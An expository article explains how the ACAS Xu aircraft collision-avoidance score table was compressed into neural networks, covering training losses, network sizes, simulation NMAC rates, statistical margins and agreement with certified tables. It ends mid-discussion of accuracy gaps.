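# Neural networks as compressed controllers in safety-critical systems, and how they could be certified

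## The collision avoidance table and the limits of aircraft computers

A compressed controller is a small representation, usually a neural network, that replaces a control table too large for the computer that has to store it. Engineers compute such tables in advance for systems in which a wrong output can kill people. The most studied example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose table of turning instructions takes up more than two gigabytes. In 2016 Julian, Lopez and colleagues, in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, proposed replacing that table with a neural network about a thousandth of its size. They also conceded "significant certification concerns". Aviation authorities approve software by checking it against written requirements, but nobody can tell how a network will behave by reading the numbers inside it. Much of the research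 since then has sought other evidence that might satisfy an authority.

### From rules to a table

Airspace design and air traffic control are the main means of keeping aircraft apart. An onboard collision avoidance system is the last safeguard, active mainly in the final minute before a possible collision. It tracks the other aircraft (the intruder), estimates whether the intruder and the aircraft carrying the system (the ownship) are on course to collide, and if so issues an advisory, a short instruction to manoeuvre.

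Since the 1990s, large airliners have carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), whose logic is a collection of if-then rules. TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines, assumes that pilots respond after five seconds, and picks the mildest climb or descent that gives enough separation. This works as long as crews do what the rules assume. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend although its TCAS advised a climb. The other crew was also descending, as its own TCAS advised. The rules did not reverse either advisory, and the aircraft collided. Growing traffic also brought more nuisance alerts. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that this was hard to fix because changing any one rule can shift the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that are hard to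 predict.

The Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, therefore backed a successor, ACAS X. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes a system that uses a large table of numbers instead of manoeuvre rules. A computer has optimised the table against a statistical model of how aircraft and pilots behave. In the paper's simulations, the new logic cut collision risk by 47 per cent and alerts by 40 per cent compared with TCAS.

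ACAS X is a family of collision avoidance systems. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, issues climb and descend advisories as TCAS does. The International Civil Aviation Organization adopted it in November 2022, and it was approved for European airspace in March 2025, according to Bianco's *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, adds left and right turns because many of these aircraft cannot climb or descend fast enough to avoid a collision. The table for these turns is the one that is too large for aircraft computers.

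### How the scores come about

The table is based on a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a problem in which one must make repeated choices without knowing exactly what each will lead to. The process has a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action, and a reward or penalty for each step. In a toy example from Kochenderfer and colleagues, action A in state 2 leads to state 1 with a probability of 60 per cent and back to state 2 with a probability of 40 per cent, and a transition elsewhere in the example carries a penalty of ten points.

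For collision avoidance, the states are the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, and the actions are the advisories. The probabilities account for random accelerations by the intruder and the varying delay before a pilot responds. The designers set a very large penalty for a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which the aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically. They set small penalties for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory, because pilots lose trust in a system that keeps giving unnecessary alerts. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one NMAC in ten would be an actual collision, but with this definition simulators do not have to model the shape of each aircraft.

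Dynamic programming then finds the best action for every state by working backwards from the moment of possible collision. Take some invented numbers. A collision scores −1,000, a miss scores 0, and any advisory to manoeuvre costs 10. One step before the end, in a certain state, doing nothing leads to collision with a probability of 30 per cent, climbing with 5 per cent and descending with 2 per cent. The expected scores are −300 for doing nothing, −60 for climbing (−50 for the risk, −10 for the advisory) and −30 for descending. Descending wins, and −30 becomes the value of that state. Once every state in this last column has a value, the computer moves one time step back and repeats the sum, using the values it has just found in place of the −1,000 and the 0. In symbols, the score Q of action a in state s is

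Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

where R is the immediate reward, P the probability of reaching the next state s′, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The sum runs over all next states.

The procedure takes account of every possible trajectory without listing them. The 2012 vertical logic had more possible trajectories than there are particles in the universe, but the procedure took only about ten minutes on one thread of a desktop computer.

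Nobody specifies the optimised logic's behaviour in advance, and some of it surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. For example, when two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, the logic sometimes delays its alert. The delay makes sense because an early advisory might need reversing, and a few seconds later it will be clearer which aircraft will end up higher. Engineers found this behaviour by plotting slices of the table.

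### Reading an advisory off the ACAS Xu table

The horizontal table has seven inputs. Five describe the encounter in plan view: the distance to the intruder (ρ), its bearing from the ownship's nose (θ), its heading relative to the ownship's (ψ), and the speeds of the two aircraft. The sixth, τ, is the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and is the only input that describes the vertical side of the encounter. The seventh is the previous advisory, which helps keep the advisories consistent from one second to the next. For each combination of values, the table holds a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict (no manoeuvre needed), weak left and weak right (turns at 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (turns at 3 degrees per second).

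Each added variable multiplies the number of table entries by the number of values it can take, and seven variables are enough to make the table very large. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) puts the raw output of the dynamic programming at hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning out the grid where the scores vary smoothly reduced the table by a factor of 180, to 120 million states and 600 million scores, which take up 2.4 gigabytes at four bytes each. The networks imitate this smaller table. It approximates a finer grid, which itself approximates the behavior of real aircraft, so a network that matched the table perfectly would still reproduce its errors.

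Once a second the system takes new sensor measurements and looks up an advisory. If the state were known exactly, the rule would be to take the advisory with the highest score:

a* = argmax Q(s, a)

Measured values rarely fall on a grid point. Julian and colleagues describe a prototype that uses the nearest point, while Katz and colleagues describe ACAS X as interpolating between neighbouring points. The table fixes scores only at the grid points, so the scores between them depend on which method is chosen.

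Sensors are noisy, so the tracking software puts out several possible states s₁, s₂ and so on, each with a weight b. The system averages the scores over these states before it picks the highest:

a* = argmax Σ b(sᵢ) · Q(sᵢ, a)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in one state, with a weight of 0.7, the intruder will pass at a safe distance, and in the other, with a weight of 0.3, the two aircraft are on a collision course. Clear of conflict scores 0 in the first state and −100 in the second, for a weighted average of −30. A weak left turn scores −5 and −10, for an average of −6.5. The advisory is therefore to turn left, although it would have been clear of conflict if only the more likely state had been considered.

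Scores also allow a table built for one intruder to handle several. The system looks up the scores for each intruder separately and then combines them. In the method that Katz and colleagues describe, each advisory keeps its worst score over all the intruders, and the system chooses the advisory whose worst score is highest. With one intruder to the left and another equally close on the right, a turn either way scores badly against one of them, so the system may advise no manoeuvre. Julian and colleagues mention the simpler alternative of adding the scores. A representation that kept only the best advisory for each state could be far smaller, but it would lose the scores needed to average over uncertain states and to combine results from several intruders.

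### Why the table does not fit

Julian and colleagues say that modern hardware could hold the two-gigabyte table. But certifying a new aircraft computer is slow and expensive, so designers want software that runs on computers already in service. There is no formal size limit for these computers, but Julian and colleagues estimated that a representation under 120 megabytes would be small enough. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites 512 megabytes of memory for the latest variants of one widely used flight management computer, which is still too little for the table.

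Ordinary file compression helps little, because the computer would have to unpack the data into memory before using it, and it needs the whole table when several intruders are nearby. Storing each score in two bytes instead of four, which had caused no appreciable loss in an earlier version of ACAS Xa, would still leave 1.2 gigabytes, ten times the target. The system must also be fast enough to handle up to 30 intruders, each with several weighted states, which means hundreds of evaluations within the one second between advisories.

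The case for compression is therefore partly economic. It holds only while approving a neural network on an old computer costs less than approving conventional software on a new one, and the cost of approving a neural network is still unknown.

### What a network puts in the table's place

A feed-forward neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It passes its inputs through layers of simple units to produce outputs. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. In the ACAS Xu networks, that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

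A network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs is enough to see how this works. Let d be the distance to the intruder and v the closing speed, in arbitrary units:

- first hidden unit: h₁ = ReLU(2v − d)
- second hidden unit: h₂ = ReLU(d − v − 2)
- score for clear of conflict: −6h₁ + h₂
- score for a turn: −h₁ − 1

With d = 3 and v = 2, the first unit gives 1. The second would give −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. Clear of conflict scores −6 and the turn scores −2, so the advisory is to turn. When the intruder is farther away, at d = 5, the hidden units give 0 and 1, the scores are 1 and −1, and the advisory is clear of conflict. The networks for ACAS Xu work the same way, but with more layers, thousands of weights and five outputs, one for each advisory. Training automatically sets the weights so that the outputs come close to the scores in the table.

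If the weight in front of v in the example is changed from 2 to 3, the first unit gives 1 instead of 0 at d = 5, the scores become −5 and −2, and the advisory switches to a turn. At d = 3 the scores also change, but the advisory stays the same. An engineer can look up, judge, and correct one entry in the table without touching any other, whereas changing a weight affects the scores for a great many situations at once. Julian and colleagues encountered this problem when they deleted the smallest weights from a trained network to make it faster. Removing 40 per cent of the connections did little harm, but removing 80 per cent altered the advisories drastically, in scattered places all over the state space.

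Nobody has checked the table's 600 million scores by eye, but a computer can go through all of them, and anyone who finds a bad entry knows exactly which situation it concerns.

### What an authority normally checks, and against which table

To get aircraft software approved, the developer ordinarily writes down what the software must do, breaks this down into more detailed requirements, and traces each requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it. Tests then show that the code meets each requirement, and the tracing shows that no code is there without a reason. A score table fits into this process fairly easily because the program that reads it is short and the table itself can serve as the requirement. Kochenderfer and colleagues presented the table as something that authorities could standardise and certify, then give to manufacturers. A trained network is hard to certify under existing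 standards mainly because its weights can't be traced to any requirement.

It is not entirely obvious which table counts as the requirement, because the first compression studies used a prototype, years before an official specification existed. EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation equipment, published that specification in December 2020 as *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (ED-275). Its American counterpart, RTCA, published the standard as DO-386. The 764-page volume on algorithms covers intruder tracking and the separate modules for vertical and horizontal advisories. It does not explain how the tables were optimised, so a manufacturer receives them as finished data.

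Much of the later research uses HorizontalCAS, a simplified open-source system modelled on the early prototypes, instead of the standard or the original prototype. HorizontalCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 ft per second, which removes two of the seven variables, and has about two million states. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the full range of conditions in the standard at a similar spacing would take about 1.2 billion states for each part of the table that HorizontalCAS treats separately, compared with 53,792 now. The real grid seems to be much coarser than this extrapolation assumes. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) used tables that they describe as certified and for which they cite ED-275. They count 41 distances, 39 bearings, 39 relative headings, 12 speeds for each aircraft and 10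 values of τ, which makes nearly 90 million states for each of the five previous advisories. Each of the five tables takes up 944 megabytes, and none of the four small embedded computers they tried could load one.

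## Training a network to stand in for the table

The network that Julian and colleagues proposed in 2016 takes the table's seven inputs and produces all five scores in one pass. The software that averages over uncertain states and combines results for several intruders can therefore stay as it is.

### Fitting 600 million scores

The weights start as random numbers, so the first outputs are useless. Training adjusts the weights in small steps. The computer takes a batch of states from the table, runs them through the network and compares the outputs with the table's scores. A formula called the loss function turns the differences into a single number, the loss, which is large when the fit is poor. The computer uses calculus to find whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss. It then adjusts all the weights accordingly and takes the next batch.

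In the 2016 work, each batch held 65,536 states, so one pass through all 120 million states, called an epoch, took about 1,800 steps. Julian and colleagues ran 1,200 epochs over four days on a machine with four graphics processors. To speed up training, they first rescaled the inputs and scores to a mean of zero and a range of one. They also compared several rules for choosing the size of each step, and training was fastest with one called AdaMax. They tried networks with three to seven hidden layers and found little benefit in going beyond six.

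Julian and colleagues fixed the network's size in advance at about 600,000 weights, because that many fit into a few megabytes, so each weight has to account for a thousand of the table's scores. Simpler formulas are too inaccurate. In their 2018 paper, they tried linear regression, which multiplies each input by one number and adds up the results. Its typical error (root mean square) was 17.9 points, about what one would get by guessing the table's average score every time. The network's error was 0.92 points.

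In most machine learning, developers hold back some data to test whether a network can handle cases it was not trained on. A network that has merely memorised its training examples, a fault known as overfitting, does badly on that test. The score table is complete, so every state in which the network can be compared with the table is also a training example. Julian and colleagues measured the error on all of these states. Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, also trained and tested on the whole table, and remarked that overfitting was for once welcome. However, the table has no entries between its grid points, so even a perfect fit to it would not show what the network does there.

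### Why squared error spoils the ranking

The usual loss for fitting numbers is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between output and target. Networks trained with it on the ACAS Xu table gave accurate scores but often the wrong advisory. In many states the best and second-best advisories have nearly the same score, so a small error can swap them and may change a left turn to a right turn.

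One could instead train the network only to name the best advisory. There is a standard loss for that, categorical cross-entropy, but it ignores the scores, which the system still needs. Julian and colleagues wanted both, so they made the squared error lopsided. They described the function in words and a graph. As a formula, with e(a) for the network's score of advisory a minus the table's score, it is

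L(s) = Σ w(a) · e(a)²

where the sum runs over the five advisories and the factor w(a) is

- 4c if a is the table's best advisory and the network scores it too low
- c if a is any other advisory and the network scores it too high
- 1 in all other cases

Here c is a constant greater than 1. The 4 compensates for each state having one best advisory and four others.

The example below shows the effect in a single state, using invented scores and c = 5. The table's best advisory is weak left, narrowly ahead of weak right. Three networks match the table's scores for every advisory except these two.

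| | Table | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Weak left | −10 | −11 | −9 | −8 |
| Weak right | −11 | −10 | −12 | −13 |
| Strong left | −14 | −14 | −14 | −14 |
| Strong right | −15 | −15 | −15 | −15 |
| Sum of squared errors | | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Asymmetric loss | | 25 | 2 | 8 |

Under squared error, A and B are equally good and C is the worst, although only A would turn the aircraft the wrong way. The asymmetric loss gives A a penalty of 20 for scoring weak left too low and 5 for scoring weak right too high, while B and C receive only the ordinary penalty for their errors. Training therefore moves the weights away from A, even if that means making errors as large as C's.

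In states where the table calls for a turn, the network matched the table's advisory 72–74 per cent of the time when trained with squared error and 90–94 per cent with the asymmetric loss. Over the whole table, the best advisory changed in only 2.07 per cent of states. This figure looks better because much of the table is a uniform region where the advisory is "clear of conflict", and a network is unlikely to make mistakes there.

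The loss is designed to preserve only the best advisory in each state. Julian and colleagues found that the order of the two best advisories changed in 23.83 per cent of states, and that the order changed somewhere among the five in 37.94 per cent. This matters because the advisory that ranks first after averaging over uncertain states need not be the best one in any likely state. In the earlier example of an intruder that would probably pass at a safe distance, the turn ranked first after averaging although it came second in the more probable state. An agreement rate that compares only the best advisory in each state does not measure errors in the order of the others.

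### Fifty times too slow

The network needed less memory than the table but more computing time. A table lookup reads a few numbers, whereas evaluating the network takes some 600,000 multiplications. On the 2016 test machine, one evaluation took 0.32 milliseconds, about a hundred times as long as a lookup, and a library of optimised matrix routines reduced this to 0.077 milliseconds. The 2018 paper reports an average of 0.6 milliseconds on a modern computer and a fifty-fold slowdown overall.

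With the maximum of 30 intruders and, say, ten possible states for each, the 300 evaluations take 0.18 seconds at 0.6 milliseconds each. They take 1.8 seconds on an old aircraft computer that runs at a tenth of the speed, but the next advisory is due after one second. The system also looks ahead to estimate how long an advisory will last, which adds evaluations.

Julian and colleagues first tried to speed up the network by pruning, which deletes small weights. They removed 2 per cent of the connections at a time and retrained the rest after each round. Other researchers had removed 90 per cent of the connections in image-recognition networks without harm. In the ACAS Xu network, both the score error and the share of wrong advisories had doubled by the time 60 per cent were gone, so evidently few of its weights were redundant. Even that much pruning would have gained little speed, because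 a pruned network needs extra computation to keep track of which connections remain.

The successful approach divided the table among 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and τ, the time to loss of vertical separation. The previous advisory has five possible values and τ has nine: 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds, according to MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks*. Each network takes the five remaining variables as inputs and has six hidden layers of 45 units, with about 11,000 weights in all. Only one network runs for any given state, so the computation shrinks about fifty-fold while the total storage stays roughly the same. The array ran 3 per cent faster than the table. Each network took about two hours to train, and four processors trained the whole set in a day.

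The drawback is that a network trained for τ = 20 learns nothing from the data for τ = 40. Julian and colleagues found that this did little harm. Boniol and colleagues have since questioned the choice of τ for another reason. They converted the certified tables into decision diagrams, which select an advisory through a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, and had a program search for the order that makes the diagram smallest. The search consistently put the questions about τ last, a sign that τ has less influence on the advisory than the other variables. If they are right, the nine networks for each previous advisory largely duplicate one another, and splitting along some other variable might have given a better fit for the same storage.

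### A jump in the scores and a late adjustment

The first array of small networks performed worse than the table in simulation, and Julian and colleagues traced this to two features of the data.

One was a penalty meant to stop the system from ending an alert too early. If the previous advisory was a turn, and the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 ft of each other on their present courses, the table lowers the score for clear of conflict. Dynamic programming passes part of most penalties back to the states that lead to them, so the scores change gradually. This penalty does not spread, because once the system has issued clear of conflict, the previous advisory is no longer a turn and the penalty no longer applies. The penalized states therefore form a band with a sharp edge. Far from the intruder, the score for clear of conflict is about zero outside the band and −15 or lower inside it.

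A network of this type is a continuous function, and it needs many weights to imitate a cliff. Those weights are then missing elsewhere. But the penalty follows from simple geometry, so there was no need to learn it. Let x and y be the intruder's position relative to the ownship, ahead and to the side, and u and w its relative velocity in the same directions. The closest approach comes after

t = −(x·u + y·w) / (u² + w²)

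seconds, when the intruder will be at x + t·u and y + t·w. Take an intruder 10,000 ft ahead and 3,000 ft to the side, flying the opposite way at 300 ft per second while the ownship flies at 200. Then u is −500, w is 0, and t is 20 seconds. At that moment the intruder is level with the ownship and 3,000 ft away, so the penalty applies. Had it started 4,100 ft to the side, the penalty would not apply.

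Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and had the software add it to the network's output in flight. This improved the fit throughout the table, even at close range, because all the scores depend on the same weights. With this change, the compressed controller consists of a network and a few lines of ordinary code, so a statement about the network's output alone does not establish which advisory the aircraft will get.

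Damour and colleagues found the same cliff in the larger tables they compressed, and a steeper one at distances below 5,000 ft. They left both in the data and looked for a network shape that could handle them. According to Christensen and colleagues' report of the results, networks with layers that narrow from 128 units to 16 agreed with the table slightly more often than networks with layers of equal width (95.8 against 95.4 per cent).

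The other feature was adjustments called online costs. The system changes the table's scores by fixed rules before using them, which lets designers tune its behaviour without recomputing the table. One rule lowers the scores of "clear of conflict" and of weak turns when the previous advisory was a strong turn, so that strong alerts do not end too soon.

The asymmetric loss interfered with these rules. Suppose the table scores weak left at −10 and strong left at −12, the previous advisory was strong left, and the rule subtracts 3 points from weak left (again, the numbers are invented). Weak left drops to −13, so the strong turn continues. A network trained with the asymmetric loss tends to err in the direction that keeps weak left's score higher, for example by giving −9 and −13. After the adjustment, weak left is at −12, still above strong left, so the turn eases off too early.

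Julian and colleagues fixed this by applying the online costs to the table before choosing which advisory the loss treats as best. The scores to be imitated stayed the same. In the example, strong left now counts as best, and the loss penalizes errors less when they raise its score or lower that of weak left. With this change and the separate penalty, the array behaved much like the table in simulation, with marginally fewer near mid-air collisions and somewhat more reversals. The change also ties the network to one set of online costs. If a designer later retunes them, the network may no longer respond as the table would and may need retraining.

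### The size of the released networks

The networks that most later researchers have studied differ a little from the ones in the 2018 paper. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, a paper on proving properties of neural networks, describe 45 networks with six hidden layers of 50 units each. Their outputs are costs instead of scores, so the advisory with the lowest number wins. The size of one network follows from its layout:

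- first hidden layer: 5 × 50 weights and 50 constants, or 300 numbers
- the other five hidden layers: 5 × (50 × 50 + 50), or 12,750 numbers
- output layer: 50 × 5 weights and 5 constants, or 255 numbers

Each network therefore has 13,305 numbers, which take up 53,220 bytes at four bytes each. All 45 networks together have 598,725 numbers and take up 2.4 megabytes. This is almost exactly the size of the single large network of 2016, and a fiftieth of the 120 megabytes that Julian and colleagues considered small enough. Katz, Barrett and colleagues give the total as "less than 3MB".

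Some later papers give far larger sizes. Damour and colleagues write that the 45 networks cut the memory from 4 gigabytes to 150 megabytes, citing the *Reluplex* paper. They also report sizes of 122 and 218 megabytes for networks they trained themselves. Christensen and colleagues repeat these figures and attribute them to the use of large networks. But the 122-megabyte figure is for a design with six hidden layers of 50 units, the same design as the released networks, and 122 megabytes could hold nearly 2,300 networks of that size.

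The figures are almost certainly wrong. Damour and colleagues also say that the pieces of the table they keep as a backup take up about a tenth as much memory as the networks. For this design the pieces take up 162 kilobytes, which fits a total of about 2 megabytes, not 122. In a later talk, Pagetti (2023), one of the paper's authors, described the saving as a reduction from 4 gigabytes to 3 megabytes. Somebody may have mistaken the total for the size of one network and multiplied it by 45 again, which would give 135 megabytes, but this is a guess. The mistake matters because a 150-megabyte controller would miss the 120-megabyte target.

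Smaller differences come from how the networks were saved and released. The 2016 network takes up 5 megabytes instead of 2.4 when its weights are saved as text. MathWorks also points out that two versions of the released networks are in circulation. One accepts feet and radians directly, and the other, from a competition for verification software, needs its inputs and outputs rescaled.

### Smaller aircraft and newer designs

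Small drones have even less memory to spare. The ACAS X family includes a version for them, ACAS sXu, also based on score tables. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (2020), Irfan, Julian and colleagues compressed an early prototype's horizontal table, which had 121 million states and about 2 gigabytes of scores. They used the asymmetric loss and trained 50 networks, one for each pairing of a previous advisory with one of ten values of τ. Each network has five hidden layers of 30 units. In flight, the software rounds τ down to the nearest of the ten values, so it switches networks as the countdown passes one of them, such as 40 or 20 seconds.

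Irfan and colleagues also changed the inputs, replacing the intruder's distance and bearing with its position ahead and to the side of the ownship. They did this to simplify their later proofs about whole encounters, but it also removes a discontinuity. When an intruder crosses directly behind the ownship, its bearing jumps from 180 to −180 degrees although it has hardly moved, and a network that takes the bearing as an input can give different scores on the two sides.

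| Design | Networks | Numbers in each | Total at 4 bytes | Same advisory as the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and colleagues, 2016 | 1 | about 600,000 | 2.4 MB | 97.9% of states |
| Julian and colleagues, 2018 | 45 | 10,850 | 2.0 MB | not given |
| Released networks | 45 | 13,305 | 2.4 MB | not given |
| Irfan and colleagues | 50 | 4,055 | 0.8 MB | 94.4% of states |

The drone networks are a third of the size of the others but give more than twice as many wrong advisories as the single network of 2016, which stood in for a different table. A constant could replace five of the 50 networks, because the table always gives clear of conflict at the highest value of τ, 101 seconds. When the paper appeared, a small drone had already flown with the table version of ACAS sXu, and tests with the networks were planned.

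All these designs use the ReLU and roughly the 2016 layout. Christensen and colleagues are the first to vary the design systematically, on HorizontalCAS and its vertical counterpart VerticalCAS. They compared the ReLU with two variants, one that lets a small fraction of each negative number through and one that replaces the sharp bend at zero with a smooth curve. They also varied the number and width of the layers and the form of the output. The best networks had three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units and used one-hot encoding, in which the target is 1 for the correct advisory and 0 for the others. These networks matched at least 97 per cent of the data.

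One-hot targets contain no scores, so this design gives up the score information that the asymmetric loss was invented to preserve. It seems to improve the choice of advisory only for some tables. Damour and colleagues had found that networks trained on scores agreed with their tables more often than networks trained on advisories alone. The two studies also had different aims. Damour and colleagues compared agreement rates, while Christensen and colleagues looked for the smallest combination of a network and a stored list of correct answers for the cases it gets wrong.

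### What the designers said about certification

None of the designers presented a network's close fit to the table as grounds for approval. The 2016 paper left certification to future work. In 2018 Julian and colleagues called the use of neural networks in certified safety-critical avionics "unprecedented" and wrote that simulations can check millions of states but cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every state. The Federal Aviation Administration sponsored both papers, but each carries a notice that the American government does not necessarily endorse its conclusions.

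Katz, Barrett and colleagues explained why testing is not enough. Earlier versions of the system had gone through 1.5 million simulated encounters. But while a table has a finite number of entries, a network computes a new answer for every measurement, so no number of test flights can rule out a bad answer somewhere between two that were tested. Katz's and Julian's groups therefore turned to mathematical proof, for example that the network will always issue an alert when an intruder is close.

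The 2016 paper also suggested a more radical future step, training the network directly by trial and error in simulated encounters without first computing a table. That would avoid the grid's errors and make it much quicker to try out new penalties, but there would be no table to compare the network with.

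## What simulation and comparison with the table show

Engineers can test a compressed controller without proving anything about it. They can run it through simulated encounters and count the near mid-air collisions, or compare its advisories with the table's in every state. The ACAS Xu networks do well in simulation, but the results of the comparison with the table are more mixed.

### Collision rates in simulation

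In 2016 Julian and colleagues connected their single large network to a simulator that generates encounters from a statistical model of air traffic. They ran more than 1.5 million encounters with varied geometries and sensor noise, and weighted each by how likely it is to occur. They recorded how often an encounter ended in an NMAC, how often the system alerted, and how often it reversed the direction of a turn. The encounter set concentrates on near misses, so the system alerted in more than half of them, and the rates do not apply to ordinary flying.

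For the 2018 paper, Julian and colleagues added a fourth measure, split alerts, in which the system gives "clear of conflict" too early and then has to alert again. The original table often did this, so they changed its scores to reduce split alerts. They tested the array of 45 small networks against the updated table in 10 million encounters.

| Controller | Encounters | NMACs per million | Alerts | Reversals | Split alerts |
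|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 1.5 million | 154.6 | 55.5% | 0.74% | not measured |
| Single network | 1.5 million | 127.2 | 53.1% | 0.69% | not measured |
| Updated table | 10 million | 147.2 | 67.1% | 2.70% | 9.69% |
| First array | 10 million | 184.6 | 56.7% | 4.75% | 7.01% |
| Array trained without the penalty | 10 million | 156.4 | 61.0% | 4.35% | 7.54% |
| Final array | 10 million | 145.1 | 65.1% | 3.14% | 8.01% |

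The single network had 18 per cent fewer NMACs than the table it imitated, and fewer alerts and reversals. The first array had 25 per cent more NMACs than the updated table. It also alerted less often, which probably accounts for some of the difference. Removing the early-ending penalty from the training data brought the array closer to the table, and so did adapting the loss to the online costs. The final array had almost the same NMAC rate as the table, with 16 per cent more reversals and 17 per cent fewer split alerts.

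They also simulated ten aircraft at once, all steered by the networks, for 80 seconds. No two came closer than 5,564 ft, but a single run is only an illustration.

### How a copy can beat its original

Although the network is an imperfect copy of the table, it avoids more collisions. Julian and colleagues attribute this to how the two behave between grid points. Their table-based prototype rounds each measurement to the nearest grid point, so its advisories change in steps, while the network's scores change smoothly with distance and angle.

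Suppose, with invented numbers, that the grid has points at 7,000 and 9,000 ft. Clear of conflict scores 4 points higher than a turn at 9,000 ft and 12 points lower at 7,000 ft. With rounding, the system advises the turn only when the intruder comes within 8,000 ft. A smooth version, whose scores change evenly between the two points, advises it from 8,500 ft. At a closing speed of 500 ft per second, that is one second earlier. The effect can be larger far from the intruder, where grids are coarser. In HorizontalCAS, the most distant points are 5,000 to 8,000 ft apart.

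Three simulated encounters fit this explanation. In one from 2016, the network and the table both advised a left turn, but the network did so sooner, and the aircraft following it passed in front of the intruder. The aircraft following the table turned too late, reversed to try to pass behind, and had a near midair collision (NMAC). In one of the 2018 examples, the network alerted seven seconds before the table, and in the other it advised the opposite direction from the table.

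However, a few chosen encounters cannot establish why the overall rate fell. Rounding can also make the table alert earlier than a smooth function would. Simulating the table with interpolated scores would be a better test. If smoothness is the reason, the interpolated table should do as well as the network. The test would also show whether the network's advantage would disappear in a system that interpolates, as ACAS X does by some accounts.

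### Which differences could be chance

The published rates come without error margins, but a rough estimate is possible. Assume that all encounters have equal weight, that they are independent, and that each controller flew its own random sample. In 1.5 million encounters, the original table then had 232 NMACs and the single network 191. Counts of rare events typically vary by about their square root, so the standard error of the difference is

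√(232 + 191) ≈ 21

The observed difference of 41 is about two standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in twenty. The same calculation for the other comparisons gives:

| Comparison | Difference in NMACs | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network and original table | −41 | 21 | 2.0 |
| First array and updated table | +374 | 58 | 6.5 |
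| Array trained without the penalty and updated table | +92 | 55 | 1.7 |
| Final array and updated table | −21 | 54 | 0.4 |

The first array was clearly worse than the table, while the final array's small advantage over the table could easily be due to chance. The increase in reversals is real on any reasonable assumption: about 44,000 extra in 10 million encounters, with a standard error of roughly 750.

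The 2016 result is harder to judge because two of the assumptions are doubtful. First, the encounters had different weights. If a few NMACs carry much of the total weight, the true margin is wider than the estimate, but if the simulator deliberately included many dangerous encounters with small weights, it is narrower. Second, the two controllers probably flew the same encounters, in which case only those with different outcomes count. For example, if 150 NMACs happened with both controllers, then 82 happened only with the table and 41 only with the network. The standard error would fall to √(82 + 41) ≈ 11, and the difference would be nearly four standard errors. Counts of shared NMACs would settle this. Without them, the claim that the network beat the table in 2016 is plausible but not secure, and the larger 2018 test did not repeat the result.

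### What a high agreement rate can hide

Simulation shows how whole encounters turn out, while comparing advisories state by state measures how closely the network reproduces the table. Julian and colleagues reported in 2018 that the single network's advisory differed from the table's in 2.02 per cent of states.

Boniol and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2026 using the released networks and the certified tables. They took one network for each of the five previous advisories and counted the states where the table gives clear of conflict separately from those where it gives a turn. The previous advisories below are in the order MathWorks lists them for the released files.

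| Previous advisory | Agreement where the table gives clear of conflict | Agreement where the table gives a turn |
|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 97.76% | 57.44% |
| Weak left | 96.58% | 69.95% |
| Weak right | 92.30% | 68.53% |
| Strong left | 98.54% | 59.58% |
| Strong right | 98.22% | 59.87% |

Overall agreement can be high even when the network often fails to match the table's turn advisories, because turns are rare in much of the table. When the intruder is more than 10,000 ft away, about 95 per cent of the advisories are clear of conflict. For 10,000 such states, 9,500 with clear of conflict and 500 with a turn, the rates in the first row imply that the network matches the table in 9,287 of the first group and 287 of the second, an overall agreement of 95.7 per cent. A device that always gave clear of conflict would score 95 per cent without ever advising a turn.

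Within 5,000 ft, only about 15 per cent of the advisories are clear of conflict. If the network's two rates held there too, its overall agreement would drop to 63 per cent. The average therefore depends heavily on how many distant, easy states the grid contains.

In the best recent results, Christensen and colleagues compared their networks with every state of the simplified systems and found average agreement of 99.65 per cent for HorizontalCAS and 97.77 per cent for VerticalCAS. That still leaves about 7,500 wrong advisories in the horizontal system and 814,000 in the much larger vertical one. The averages do not show how many of these errors occur when the aircraft needs to manoeuvre.

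### Are the networks really that inaccurate?

The averaging effect does not fully explain the gap between the 2018 and 2026 results. For a previous advisory of weak right, the network was wrong in 7.7 per cent of the clear-of-conflict states alone, so its overall error must be at least that high, nearly four times the 2.02 per cent of 2018. The gap is even wider for turns. The single network had kept 90–94 per cent of the turns in its own table, while the released networks kept 57–70 per cent of those in the certified tables.

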